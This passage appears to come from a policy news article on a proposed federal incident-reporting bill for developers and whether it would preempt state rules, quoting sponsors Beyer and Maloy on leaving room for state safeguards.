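The drawback is that developers might face several sets of rules. It also isn't always clear which of two rules is stronger. For example, one state might require a short report within 24 hours and another a detailed one within a week. Federal health-privacy law has a floor of this kind, and lawyers have to compare it with state laws provision by provision. Congress could reduce the burden by creating a single federal incident form that every state had to accept, while letting them add their own safeguards.

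Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so its terms could change substantially before a vote. Maloy's support may be the most important thing about the outline, because she wants to leave room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". This suggests that a law without broad preemption could attract at least some of the Republicans it would need.
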